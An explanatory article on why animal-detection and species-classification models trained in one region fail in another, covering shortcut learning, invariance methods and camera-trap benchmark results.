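# Animal detection cues that work in one region and fail in another

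## What a detection cue is and how it can be tied to a region

Ecologists use software that detects or identifies animals in images to sort photographs from automatic cameras in forests and on savannas, and some carmakers use it to warn drivers of large animals on the road. Developers train a model for this task by giving it many images labeled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The procedure does not specify which features of an image the model should use, so the model can rely on any feature that predicts the right answer in the training images. Some of these features do not predict the right answer in other parts of the world.

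*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the problem with three photographs of cows. It lists the five labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, returned for each photograph, along with the service's confidence in each label, which is the probability the model assigned to it. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the first label was "cow", at 0.99, followed closely by "pasture" and "grass". For cows on a beach, the labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels for another beach photograph included "mammal", at 0.96, but not "cow". These results suggest that the service was using grass to recognise cows, but three photographs cannot prove it, because they may also differ in pose, distance and light. An experiment that changes only the background is a much better test.

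A cue is any property of the input that a model uses to reach its answer. Grass that fills half the frame is not a cue if the model would give the same answer without it. A cue is region-tied if its relation to the right answer holds in the training region but not in another. For example, grass is associated with cows in the Alps, but it doesn't help a model detect cows on a beach.

### Camera traps, detectors and classifiers

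Much of the evidence on such cues comes from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. A passive infrared sensor usually triggers the camera. A lens focuses infrared radiation onto heat-sensitive crystals, and recording starts when the radiation changes rapidly, which requires both warmth and motion. *A Smart Camera Trap for Detection of Endotherms and Ectotherms* says these sensors need a temperature difference of 2.7 °C. *Distance and size matters*, a comparison of six camera models on wild birds, cites 4–5 °C and adds that most studies found the cameras worked better in cold air and recorded larger animals more often. The proportions of species in the photographs therefore don't quite match those in the landscape, and the same animals could be photographed at different rates in a hot valley than on a cold ridge.

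Wind in the trees, cars, hikers and other things besides animals trigger up to 70% of the photographs at a given location, according to Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*. Because the camera never moves, the same rock and bush appear behind every animal for months.

Most current systems sort these images in two stages. First, a detector marks where the animal is in the image. The most widely used detector, MegaDetector, draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles but does not identify species. The software then cuts out the part inside the box, the crop, and passes it to a classifier, which names the species. According to its documentation, the default version of Google's *SpeciesNet* crops tightly to the animal, resizes the crop to 480 by 480 pixels, and returns the five most likely labels with a score for each. Its label set, the list of species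 or groups that a classifier can name, has 2,498 entries, which *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) lists as mammals, birds, reptiles and others. The list is fixed, so the classifier cannot correctly name an animal that is not on it, however clear the photograph.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes detecting animals as comparatively easy and broadly transferable, and identifying their species as region-specific. This makes sense because a detector needs cues that separate animals from the background, while a classifier needs cues that distinguish the local species from one another.

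Developers test a model on images they kept out of training, since otherwise it could score well by memorising. This precaution is too weak for camera traps, which often take a burst of frames about a second apart. A random split can put one frame in training and a nearly identical one in the test. Even frames taken weeks apart by the same camera share a background. Beery and colleagues therefore split their data by camera. Of 143 locations, they used 70 for training, 68 for the final test, and five for checks during development. All the images came from the American Southwest, which kept the species consistent while the backgrounds changed. Even in this new-site test, they found that classification error roughly doubled at unfamiliar cameras. A new-region test uses images from a different geographic region, where the animals change along with the backgrounds.

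### Scenery, species mix and the animals themselves

Scenery and lighting are the cues in the cow example. Vegetation, soil, snow and the type of flash vary from place to place, and any of them can correlate with a species in the training images. Cropping each image to a rectangular box around the animal removes much of the background but leaves some, such as the ground between the legs.

The local mix of species is a less visible cue because it isn't in any single image. During training, the model learns to label unclear images as animals that were common in the training region. If nineteen out of twenty small grey blurs there were rabbits, "rabbit" is a good guess for the next blur from that region, but it will usually be wrong where most such blurs are other animals.

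An animal's shape, size, coat and movement are often safe cues for a model to use, but species vary across their range. In *Mapping black panthers*, da Silva, Kawanishi and colleagues (2017) assembled 619 records of leopards of confirmed coat colour. None of the 126 leopards in tropical grassland and savanna was black, compared with 59 of 196 (30%) in tropical moist forest. South of the Isthmus of Kra, on the Malay Peninsula, the researchers found only two records of leopards that were not black. A classifier trained on savanna photographs of leopards could easily learn to rely on visible spots, which would be a poor cue in Malaysia. American black bears also vary. They are mostly black, but *Unraveling the mystery of the glacier bear* places the cinnamon and brown forms chiefly in the arid west of the continent.

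Size can mislead in the same way, even without a camera. Fergus describes feeders that researchers in Britain are developing to deliver contraceptive bait to invasive grey squirrels. Where only greys live, being heavy enough to push open a weighted door is a good enough cue. Where protected red squirrels also live, the cue fails because larger reds can open the door too, so the design for those areas weighs each visitor and opens only above a threshold. Movement can also fail as a cue. In Australia, Volvo found that hopping kangaroos disrupted its cars' animal detection.

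### A regional cue can be correct

None of this makes regional information a defect. Experts use it all the time. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, give the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which look alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe. Their method trains one model on images and another on where and when people have recorded each species, then multiplies the two:

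P(species | image, place) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place)

In an invented example, the image model gives the spiny toad 0.6 and the European toad 0.4, but European toads are nine times as likely at this location. Multiplying the image and location probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the spiny toad and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the European toad. Rescaled so that the two sum to one, the European toad's probability is 0.86. Adding the location therefore changes the answer from spiny toad to European toad, which is most likely an improvement.

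*Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding* (2026) applies the same multiplication to real data from iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs from the public. The image model alone put the right species first for 66.17% of the photographs, and combining it with the best location model raised this to 77.30%.

The formula assumes that the image and the location carry independent information once the species is given. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds can break this assumption. If the image model already uses scenery to identify species, it is in effect using location, and multiplying by the location term counts the same evidence twice. A separate location table can also be swapped for another when the system moves to a new region, whereas a learned association with grass can't be, because it is spread across millions of trained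 parameters.

A cue can also become unreliable even if the camera doesn't move. "A squirrel in Britain is a red squirrel" was a reliable rule until people introduced the grey squirrel from North America, which then displaced the red across much of the country.

### Accuracy, error rate and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it labels incorrectly. Both depend on which animals are in the test. Suppose a classifier with two labels, impala and leopard, is tested in two regions. Each species looks exactly the same in both regions, and only the number of each differs. The classifier labels every impala correctly but only four in ten leopards, and it labels the other leopards impala.

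| | Impala images | Leopard images | Correct | Accuracy | Error rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home region | 90 | 10 | 94 | 94% | 6% | 0.77 |
| New region | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70% | 30% | 0.67 |

The error rate is five times higher in the new region, though the model is no worse at recognising either animal. It was always poor at recognising leopards, but the original region had too few of them for those errors to lower its overall accuracy much.

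Macro F1 shows that weakness more clearly. For each species, F1 combines precision (the share of images labelled leopard that show leopards) with recall (the share of leopard images labelled leopard), using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the home region, the leopard's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.57. The impala's precision is 90/96 and its recall is 1, which gives 0.97. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.77, so the ten leopards count as much as the ninety impalas. Macro F1 still falls in the new region, because the model labels more leopards as impalas, which lowers the impala label's precision.

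### What changes when a system moves

In that example only the numbers of animals changed. A real move usually changes more. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, a collection of labelled photographs from the United States and Asia, write the difference between regions as a product:

P(image, category) = P × P(object | category) × P(category)

They call the three factors context, design and prior. Any of them can differ between two regions, and some categories exist in only one region. For animals, context and design together determine what a photograph of a given species looks like, the prior is how often the species turns up, and the unshared categories are species missing from the label set. The formula treats background and object as independent within a category, which is doubtful for wildlife because, for example, black leopards and dark, wet forest occur together.

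When the same species looks different in a new region, the system needs further training on images from that region, or a model that relies less on the changed feature. Correcting the species frequencies cannot make up for a missing spot pattern. Rejecting unfamiliar-looking images does not solve the problem either. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a model trained on daylight photographs and then used on infrared ones taken at night. The infrared images differ greatly from the training images, but the model should still identify the animals because they belong to species it can name.

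Changed frequencies are easier to fix. If each species still looks the same, a rough table of what lives locally may be enough to adjust the model's answers, using the same multiplication as for the toads, with no new photographs. Google's SpeciesNet offers a cruder version of this. According to its documentation, it may predict a kangaroo for an image from England unless the user supplies a country code. With the code, the software replaces any species that its rules exclude from that country with a broader group. This kind of filter needs an accurate list, and it would also suppress the correct name of a newly arrived animal.

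Neither of those remedies works for a species outside the label set. Reweighting cannot produce a name the classifier does not have, and classifiers with fixed lists tend to give such animals a wrong name with high confidence. The stopgap is to reject the image as unknown. Huo and colleagues do this by checking whether two ways of reading the same image agree, and they score the method by how often it ranks a known animal as more familiar than an unknown one. With African animals as the known set, it scored 93.4%, barely above the 93.1% from using the classifier's own confidence. With Swedish animals, it gained about four points. Someone still has to name the rejected animal. The lasting fix is to add the label and train on it, as the Wildlife Observatory of Australia did with SpeciesNet for the musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl.

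Labels can also be too coarse. DeepFaune, a French classifier for European wildlife, uses one label, "squirrel", for all squirrels and has no label for curlew or capercaillie. When Fergus tested it and SpeciesNet on British images and required the exact local label, DeepFaune scored 56.5% and SpeciesNet 59.0%. DeepFaune reached 91.4% when scored at its own coarser level. Most of its apparent recognition errors were therefore label mismatches, which fine-tuning on new backgrounds with the old labels would not have fixed.

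Kalluri and colleagues tried to measure how much of a regional loss in accuracy comes only from differences in how often each category appears. Their model trained on American images lost 19.4 points of accuracy on Asian photographs of objects, and still lost 15.4 after they balanced the categories. Their categories include candles and mailboxes, so the proportion need not hold for wildlife. Few tests on animals try to separate these causes. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that one model's accuracy fell from 84.77% on African camera-trap images to 16.17% on American ones, but the background, lighting and species all changed at once.

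## Theory: why training favours regional cues and when data can reveal them

It is easier to see why a region-tied cue fails in an invented example where only the background changes.

Suppose a region has two equally common animals, deer and ibex. Deer usually stand on grass and ibex on rock, so the background matches the species in 90% of images. Body shape matches the species in only 80%, because many animals are distant or half hidden. Given the species, the two cues are independent, so an ibex on grass is no harder to make out than an ibex on rock.

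Now take an image where the cues conflict, an ibex-shaped animal on grass. Bayes' rule combines independent evidence by adding log-odds, where a positive total favours deer and a negative one favours ibex:

log-odds of deer = log(0.5/0.5) + log(0.9/0.1) + log(0.2/0.8) = 0 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81

The total is positive, so the best guess is deer, with a probability of 69%. For a deer-shaped animal on rock, the signs in the sum are reversed and the best guess is ibex. When the cues agree, shape raises the confidence to 97% but doesn't change the answer. The most accurate classifier possible in this region therefore gives the same answers as one that uses only the ground.

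In the new region, the animals look the same, but each species stands on grass half the time.

| Background cue | Shape cue | Share of home images | Share of images in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | 40% |
| Right | Wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Wrong | Right | 8% | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 10% |

A model that relies on the background is 90% accurate in the home region and 50% accurate in the new one, which is no better than chance. A model that relies on shape is 80% accurate in both. A developer who compares the two on home images will pick the background model because it scores ten points higher, but in the new region it will score thirty points lower than the shape model. Collecting more home images doesn't help, because the background is the better cue there.

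The model's confidence is a weak warning sign that it is failing in a new region. In the region where it was trained, its average confidence is 90%, which equals its accuracy. In the new region, its average confidence falls only to 83%, while its accuracy falls to 50%.

This result depends on shape being a weak cue. Suppose the model can also see horns, which match the species in 80% of images, independently of the other cues. When shape and horns agree, they contribute 2.77 to the log-odds, which outweighs the background's 2.20, so the background matters only when they disagree. The best home classifier now scores 93% at home and 80% in the new region, the best possible there with these cues. A region-tied cue can therefore be harmless if the stable cues are strong enough to outweigh it, and clearer pictures of the animal may help as much as more varied backgrounds.

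### Shortcut learning

Following the grass is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, so it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

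At least three rules fit the training pictures: the outline, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned, however large the test is. Unlike in the deer example, the network gained no accuracy by learning the wrong rule, and it did so because of its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

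They give several reasons why networks learn shortcuts. Training usually favours simple functions, and once a network has found a simple predictor that works, the usual measure of error drives little further learning. Larger datasets don't reliably help, because a natural association, such as cows with grassland, remains even in a million photographs.

Medicine offers a close parallel to camera traps. A model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. A wildlife classifier could similarly recognise the rock in front of a camera and name the species that usually walks past it. It would then be using two regional cues, the scenery and the local mix of species, and cropping out the rock would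 remove only the first.

### Models that are equal at home and differ elsewhere

In the deer example, anyone who trains for home accuracy gets the background model, so the failure is consistent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which training could return many different models that score about equally well at home. If shape and background both matched the species in every home image, a shape model and a background model would both score 100%, and chance details of training would decide which one the developer got.

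To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the training images. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over twenty times larger. Scores on the ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would score best on the pixelated ones.

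Pixelation is an artificial change, and the evidence is weaker for a more natural one. On ObjectNet, a test set of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, the 50 copies averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The copies did reach their answers differently, since pairs disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same categories. But they all scored about equally poorly, so picking the best seed would have gained almost nothing. Most of the loss in accuracy was common to every copy, which suggests that retraining with new seeds is a poor remedy for a move to new surroundings.

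A medical experiment in the same paper comes closer to a change of camera. Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Their scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. The researchers plotted two of the models in detail. The relation between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same for both models on the four camera types used in training, but clearly differed between them on the fifth. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the increase in variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007).

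Underspecification also makes the home test less useful for choosing between models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British genetic data, each using a different choice among near-duplicate genetic markers. The predictors' performance rankings on British and non-British people had a correlation of 0.135, so a developer could have learned very little from the British test about which predictor to use elsewhere.

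### Why one region is not enough

Even a better training method could not find the stable cue in the home images without some further assumption. The deer and ibex images contain a 90% association with background and an 80% association with shape, and nothing in them indicates which will hold in another region. The same images could come from a world where deer stand on grass everywhere but have a different build in the next country. A method that picks shape from these images would be wrong in that world. People prefer shape because they know something about animals that is not in the data.

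Splitting the home images into two random halves doesn't help either, since both halves have the same associations. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that developers often destroy useful information by shuffling together images collected under different conditions. This hides how the associations differ between sources.

Data from a second region can show which cue is stable if the reliability of one cue changes there and that of the other does not. Suppose the background matches the species in 85% of images there, and shape still matches in 80%. An animal on grass is then a deer with probability 0.90 in the first region and 0.85 in the second, whereas a deer-shaped animal is a deer with probability 0.80 in both. The developer can therefore identify shape as the stable cue without any images from the region where the model will be used.

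Ordinary training on the combined images would still favour the background over shape, because the background matches in 87.5% of them if the two regions contribute equally. Training for the best result in the worst region would also favour the background, because its worst score is 85% and shape's is 80%. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that minimising the worst error over known groups gives no direct control over the error in a group left off the list. Their omitted groups are in the training data but unlabelled, whereas a new region is absent from it, so controlling the error there can only be harder.

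### Searching for cues that stay the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the comparison between regions into a statistical test. They call each source of data an environment, which could be a region, a season or an experiment. A set of cues S is invariant if the answer Y depends on those cues in the same way in every pair of environments e and f:

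P(Y | cues in S, environment e) = P(Y | cues in S, environment f)

The method tests every possible set of cues, discards those for which the relation changes between environments, and returns only the cues that all the remaining sets share. This deliberately cautious rule limits the chance of including a cue that does not belong. With only one environment, or several identical ones, every set can pass, and the method returns no cues.

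The method would also return nothing for the deer and ibex, even with two regions. Shape alone passes the test, while background fails it both alone and combined with shape. The empty set also passes because each region is half deer, so the sets that pass have no cue in common.

Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by asking for low error as well as invariance. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, trains a network in two parts. The first part, Φ, turns an image into a set of features, and the second, w, turns the features into an answer. Φ passes if a single w is the best possible one in every training environment:

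w minimises R^e(w ∘ Φ) for every training environment e

Here R^e is the average error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. Among the pairs that pass, the method looks for the one with the lowest total error. The error must account for confidence, because "grass means deer" is the most accurate reading of the background in both regions. The model should be 90% confident in that reading in one region and 85% in the other, so no single w is best for both. Shape passes because the right confidence is 80% in each region, and it has a lower error than the empty set, which leaves the model to guess.

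The exact solution is hard to find, so in practice the method adds a penalty to ordinary training. The penalty measures how much scaling the model's output up or down would change the error in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues designed a test much like the deer example, with handwritten digits in place of animals and colour in place of grass. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment, so a model that follows colour will do far worse than chance there.

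A difference in species mix can make even an animal's shape fail the invariance test. Suppose the second region has the same species, with the same shapes, but 70% of the animals are deer. A deer-shaped animal there is a deer with probability 0.90, up from 0.80, only because deer are more common. Peters and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nothing acts directly on the answer, but species mix differs between almost any two regions. Developers have labels for the training images, so they can avoid the problem by first balancing the species within each training region. They would still have to adjust for the local mix after the move.

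Another approach is to train a model normally and then measure how strongly its answers respond to each feature in each environment. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proves that this separates causal features from spurious ones exactly in a linear model where only the spurious features shift between environments. Its method and invariant risk minimisation each catch some spurious features that the other misses. This approach and that of Peters and colleagues both need a list of named features to test. The pixels in an image are not labelled "grass" or "horns", so invariant risk minimisation has to find such features itself, which is much harder.

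### How many regions it takes

Two regions were enough in the deer example because it had only one background cue. Real scenery has many, and a combination of them can look stable by accident. Suppose grass and red soil are both associated with deer, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.2 in one region and 0.4 and 0.8 in another. Each strength changes between regions, but their sum is 1.2 in both, so a score that adds the two cues looks as reliable as body shape. In a third region, with strengths of 0.1 and −0.3, the sum is −0.2 and the score slightly favours ibex.

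Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this can happen. In their model, each image mixes stable features with d_e regional ones. Both kinds depend on the species and have Gaussian noise, but the relationship between species and regional features changes from one environment to another. If the mixing is linear, invariant risk minimisation finds the best predictor that uses only stable features once there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, its best solution also uses regional features, because this gives a lower training error than the stable predictor. In the soil example d_e is 2, so a third training region would have exposed the false score.

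This is a demanding requirement. Beery and colleagues trained on 70 camera locations, and if each location counts as an environment, the threshold allows at most 69 dimensions of scenery. That might be enough to describe vegetation and light crudely. But all 70 locations were in the American Southwest, so they could reveal little about cues that vary only between continents, such as the coat colour of leopards. The result depends on how many different ways the associations have varied, and 70 similar cameras may show fewer of them than five cameras on five continents. Arjovsky and colleagues are more hopeful. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, though they could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear models.

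The theoretical result is worse when features mix nonlinearly, as they do in photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on images resembling any of the training environments, and all the features on other images. Almost all the training images fall in the first group, so the predictor looks invariant and incurs almost no penalty. In a sufficiently different region, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly every image, and if the regional associations reverse there, it gets almost every image wrong.

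Their theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the training objective would hardly discourage it, but not that training a real network would produce one. The proof also assumes unlimited images from each environment and the same species mix throughout. The theory therefore removes the guarantee without predicting failure, and only tests on real camera-trap images can show whether invariance-style training beats ordinary training.

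### A guarantee that needs only one training region

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, instead assume that the true rule and the learned rule both use only a few of the available features. The learned rule then works in the new region if the features that either rule uses have the same joint distribution there as in the training region, even if everything else changes completely.

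In the simplest version, the input has n features and each rule uses at most k of them. Let d measure how flexible the allowed rules are (their VC dimension). The number of training examples must be at least

C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε, both at home and in any new region that meets the condition. The number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a long list of irrelevant ones costs little. The main step of the proof is short. Whether the two rules disagree on an image depends only on the features they use, so if those features are distributed as before, the rules disagree as often as before.

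The condition has to cover the features used by the learned rule as well as those used by the true rule. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a pixel that is always red in the training photographs of cats and dogs. A model could learn to give the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. It would be perfect in training and always wrong on photographs with a yellow pixel, although the cats and dogs had not changed.

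Checking the features one at a time is not enough either. In the deer example, grass appears in half the images in both regions, and so do deer-shaped animals, so a developer who compared only how common each cue was would find no change. The difference is in how often the two cues agree, which falls from 74% of home images to 50% of new ones.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for approximate matches and imperfect labels, with the bound

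error in the new region ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε

Here opt is the lowest possible error at home, and λ is the lowest sum of home and new-region errors that any single rule can achieve. The number r measures the overlap and equals 1 for a perfect match. For the deer, opt is 0.10 and λ is 0.40, because the shape rule has a 20% error in each region. Cues conflict in 26% of images at home and 50% in the new region, so r is 0.52. The bound is therefore 0.96 plus ε, which is too loose to help decide whether to deploy a model, since it allows an error of at least 96% when the background model's true error is 50%.

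Their experiment on real data is more encouraging, though it involves incomes, not animals. They trained models on Californian census records to predict who earned over $50,000, and tested them in Texas. The most accurate model in Texas used about 100 of the 711 available columns and scored 86.8%, while one that used about 700 scored 77.3%. Both scored about 87.6% on withheld Californian records, so testing in California barely distinguished them. Choosing the model with the highest Californian score would still have worked fairly well, since that model used about 450 columns and scored 86.2% in Texas. The experiment supports using fewer features, but the researchers compared only individual columns between the states and did not know which ones the true rule used, so they could not check the theorem's condition.

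Nobody can check this condition directly for images. Almost any useful rule depends on thousands of pixels, so the few features would have to be things like horns and outline, which the network constructs internally. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, but horns are not a weighted sum of pixels. The animals themselves may also vary between regions. A rule that uses only the leopard's coat is very sparse, but the condition still fails because coats differ between the savanna and Malaysia.

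### Splitting the error between the two kinds of cue

After a model has moved, a developer may want to know how much of its error comes from region-tied cues. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formula for this. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides, and in deployment it adds none. Let h be the model's output, y the right answer, and h̄ the model's output averaged over the spurious part while the core part stays fixed. Then, in deployment,

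average of (h − y)² = average of (h̄ − y)² + average of (h − h̄)²

The first term is the error that would remain if the spurious part no longer affected the output. The second is the extra error that the spurious part adds, which is never negative.

In the deer example, let y be 1 for a deer and 0 for an ibex, and let h be the probability that the best home classifier assigns to deer. For a deer-shaped animal, h is 0.97 on grass and 0.31 on rock. The average of h in the new region, h̄, is 0.64. The total squared error there is 0.296. The first term contributes 0.185, and the second, which is due to the background, contributes 0.111, a little over a third of the total.

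Averaging out the background in a finished model is less effective than training a model on shape alone. The averaged model has an error of 0.185, whereas the shape-only model would have an error of 0.16. The averaged model does worse because it gives a deer-shaped animal a 64% chance of being a deer, when the correct figure is 80%.

The formula holds only if the spurious part carries no extra information in the new region. If grass still made deer slightly more likely there, the two terms would no longer add up to the total, and removing the background's influence could do harm. Backgrounds rarely become completely uninformative, so for real images the split would be approximate at best.

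Tanaka and colleagues developed it for a problem where they could control this. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical function. Some algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order cannot affect which algorithm wins. Any change in the prediction is therefore a mistake. On the original functions, a model with all the features had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its R² fell to 0.23 after the stretching. A model limited to features that stretching cannot alter had an R² of 0.45 both before and after, just as the shape model scored 80% in both regions.

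No transformation of a wildlife photograph is guaranteed to change the region and leave the species unchanged. Pasting an animal onto a new background comes close, but it can leave unnatural edges or lighting, and it doesn't change coats or builds that differ between regions. Even in their controlled setting, Tanaka and colleagues found that protection against one kind of change did not extend to others. When they withheld each type of function from training in turn, R² was negative for all 36 combinations of features, training method and algorithms, including those that had performed well under stretching.

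## Camera-trap tests at new sites and in new regions

In theory, a model used at a new site or in a new region could lose anywhere from none to nearly all of its accuracy. Tests on real camera-trap images measure the actual loss, and tests at new sites are the mildest kind.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Beery and colleagues picked 20 cameras at random from a larger collection in the American Southwest. These cameras had taken 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal, mostly single species such as the coyote, though "bird" was also a class. The researchers used ten cameras for training, nine for testing at unseen sites, and one to decide when to stop training.

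The test at seen sites used the same ten cameras as training, with photographs from even days for training and from odd days for testing. Vegetation and animals change with the seasons, so a single cut-off date, though simpler, would have tested the model on unfamiliar scenes even at familiar cameras.

They used an Inception-v3 classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows its error on images that contain an animal, and the scores of a detector they trained on images from the same cameras.

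| Test | Seen sites | Unseen sites |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier error, whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Classifier error, crops | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Classifier error, crops, most confident frame of each burst | 7.06% | 15.77% |
| Detector score, single frames | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Detector score, most confident frame of each burst | 84.8 | 84.1 |

Cropping more than halved the error at both familiar and new sites. It did not narrow the relative gap between them, since the error was 2.4 times as high at new sites with crops and 2.2 times as high with whole images.

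Beery and colleagues wondered whether a network would rely more on the background if it had to find the animal as well as name it. Their first version did both, because it had an extra label for empty frames. Removing the empty frames only lowered the error at unseen sites from 41.08% to 41.04%, so the double task can't explain much of the loss of accuracy there.

The detector lost far less. On single frames, its mean average precision, which is high when the boxes it is most confident about are correct, fell by about seven points. When the researchers counted only the most confident box in each burst, the detector scored nearly the same at both kinds of site. This supports the view that finding an animal transfers better than naming it, although the detector was not very good anywhere. To find 95% of the animals, a user would have had to accept about 99 false boxes for every correct one.

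They also estimated how much extra training data would offset the move to new sites. At seen sites, about 500 training examples of a class gave an error of 5.33% on crops, measured here from the precision-recall curve. At unseen sites, the same error required 10,000 examples, twenty times as many. This estimate is much less certain than the error rates because it comes from lines fitted through one point per class, which on average explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes (r² = 0.261). It also compares common animals with rare ones, which differ in size and shape. No one tested the effect of adding photographs of a single species.

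A change of cameras could also raise the error by changing which animals appear, as with the impalas and leopards. Beery and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the species occurred in similar proportions in the two test sets. That is a good argument against a change in the overall species mix, but the mix at each camera could still matter, because it varied from camera to camera. Suppose one camera photographs 90 bobcats and 10 coyotes, and another photographs 10 bobcats and 90 coyotes. A model that recognises the rock in front of each camera and predicts the species most common there will be 90% accurate. If two new cameras also photograph 100 bobcats and 100 coyotes between them, the model won't recognise the rocks and will have to guess, so its accuracy will drop to about 50% even though the overall proportions are identical.

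### The size of the loss elsewhere

Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) reported a larger loss of accuracy in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*. They tested six networks on 47,279 Parks Canada images from 36 camera locations in Alberta's parks. The locations ranged from dense forest to cliff sides, and the 55 classes ranged from elk to snowmobiles. The best single network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at locations it had trained on to 68.7% at new ones.

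The figure for familiar locations is probably too high. The researchers chose the test images at random, so many of them had near-copies from the same burst in the training set. Beery and colleagues kept bursts together and took training and test images from different days, so near-copies affect their comparison less. The figure for new locations may be too low as a measure of recognition, because some species, such as the Canada goose, occurred at only a few locations. If all of those locations were in the test set, the model had never seen the species in training.

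Schneider and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the new-site test five times, each time withholding a different fifth of the locations. Accuracy varied between the runs with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a result from a single batch of new cameras, let alone from one new camera, could easily be several points too high or too low. The team also gives ecologists a rule of thumb that reliable recognition of a species takes about 1,000 training images. That figure is based only on familiar locations, and Beery and colleagues' results suggest that a new site would need many more.

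Models work better at new sites when the task is simpler. In the 2018 iWildCam challenge, which Beery and colleagues organised, entrants only had to determine whether an image contained an animal. The organisers' own model was 74.1% accurate at unseen cameras. The winner, Stefan Schneider, reached 93.4% by combining five networks that worked on very small versions of the images. He also tried a method for removing the model's associations with location, but it did not improve the result.

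### The iWildCam benchmark

The new-site test became standard when Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included a later version of iWildCam in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for measuring how well models perform under distribution shift. This version has 203,029 images from 323 cameras, with 182 labels, one of which is "empty". Ocellated turkeys and impalas are both among the most common animals, so the cameras span more than one continent. The test is still of new sites rather than new regions, because Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, 243 to training and 48 to the main test. When a test camera photographs impalas, some training cameras usually do too.

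A ResNet-50 trained on whole images in the standard way had a macro F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) of 47.0 at cameras in its training data and 31.0 at new cameras, while its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the images are empty, and the ten most common labels make up roughly 69% of the dataset, so a model can keep most of its accuracy while getting worse at identifying the rare species that conservationists often care about most. In Alberta, accuracy fell more sharply, by 27 points, while F1 fell only from 0.794 to 0.698. This may be because the networks there already did badly on many rare classes, which left F1 less room to fall.

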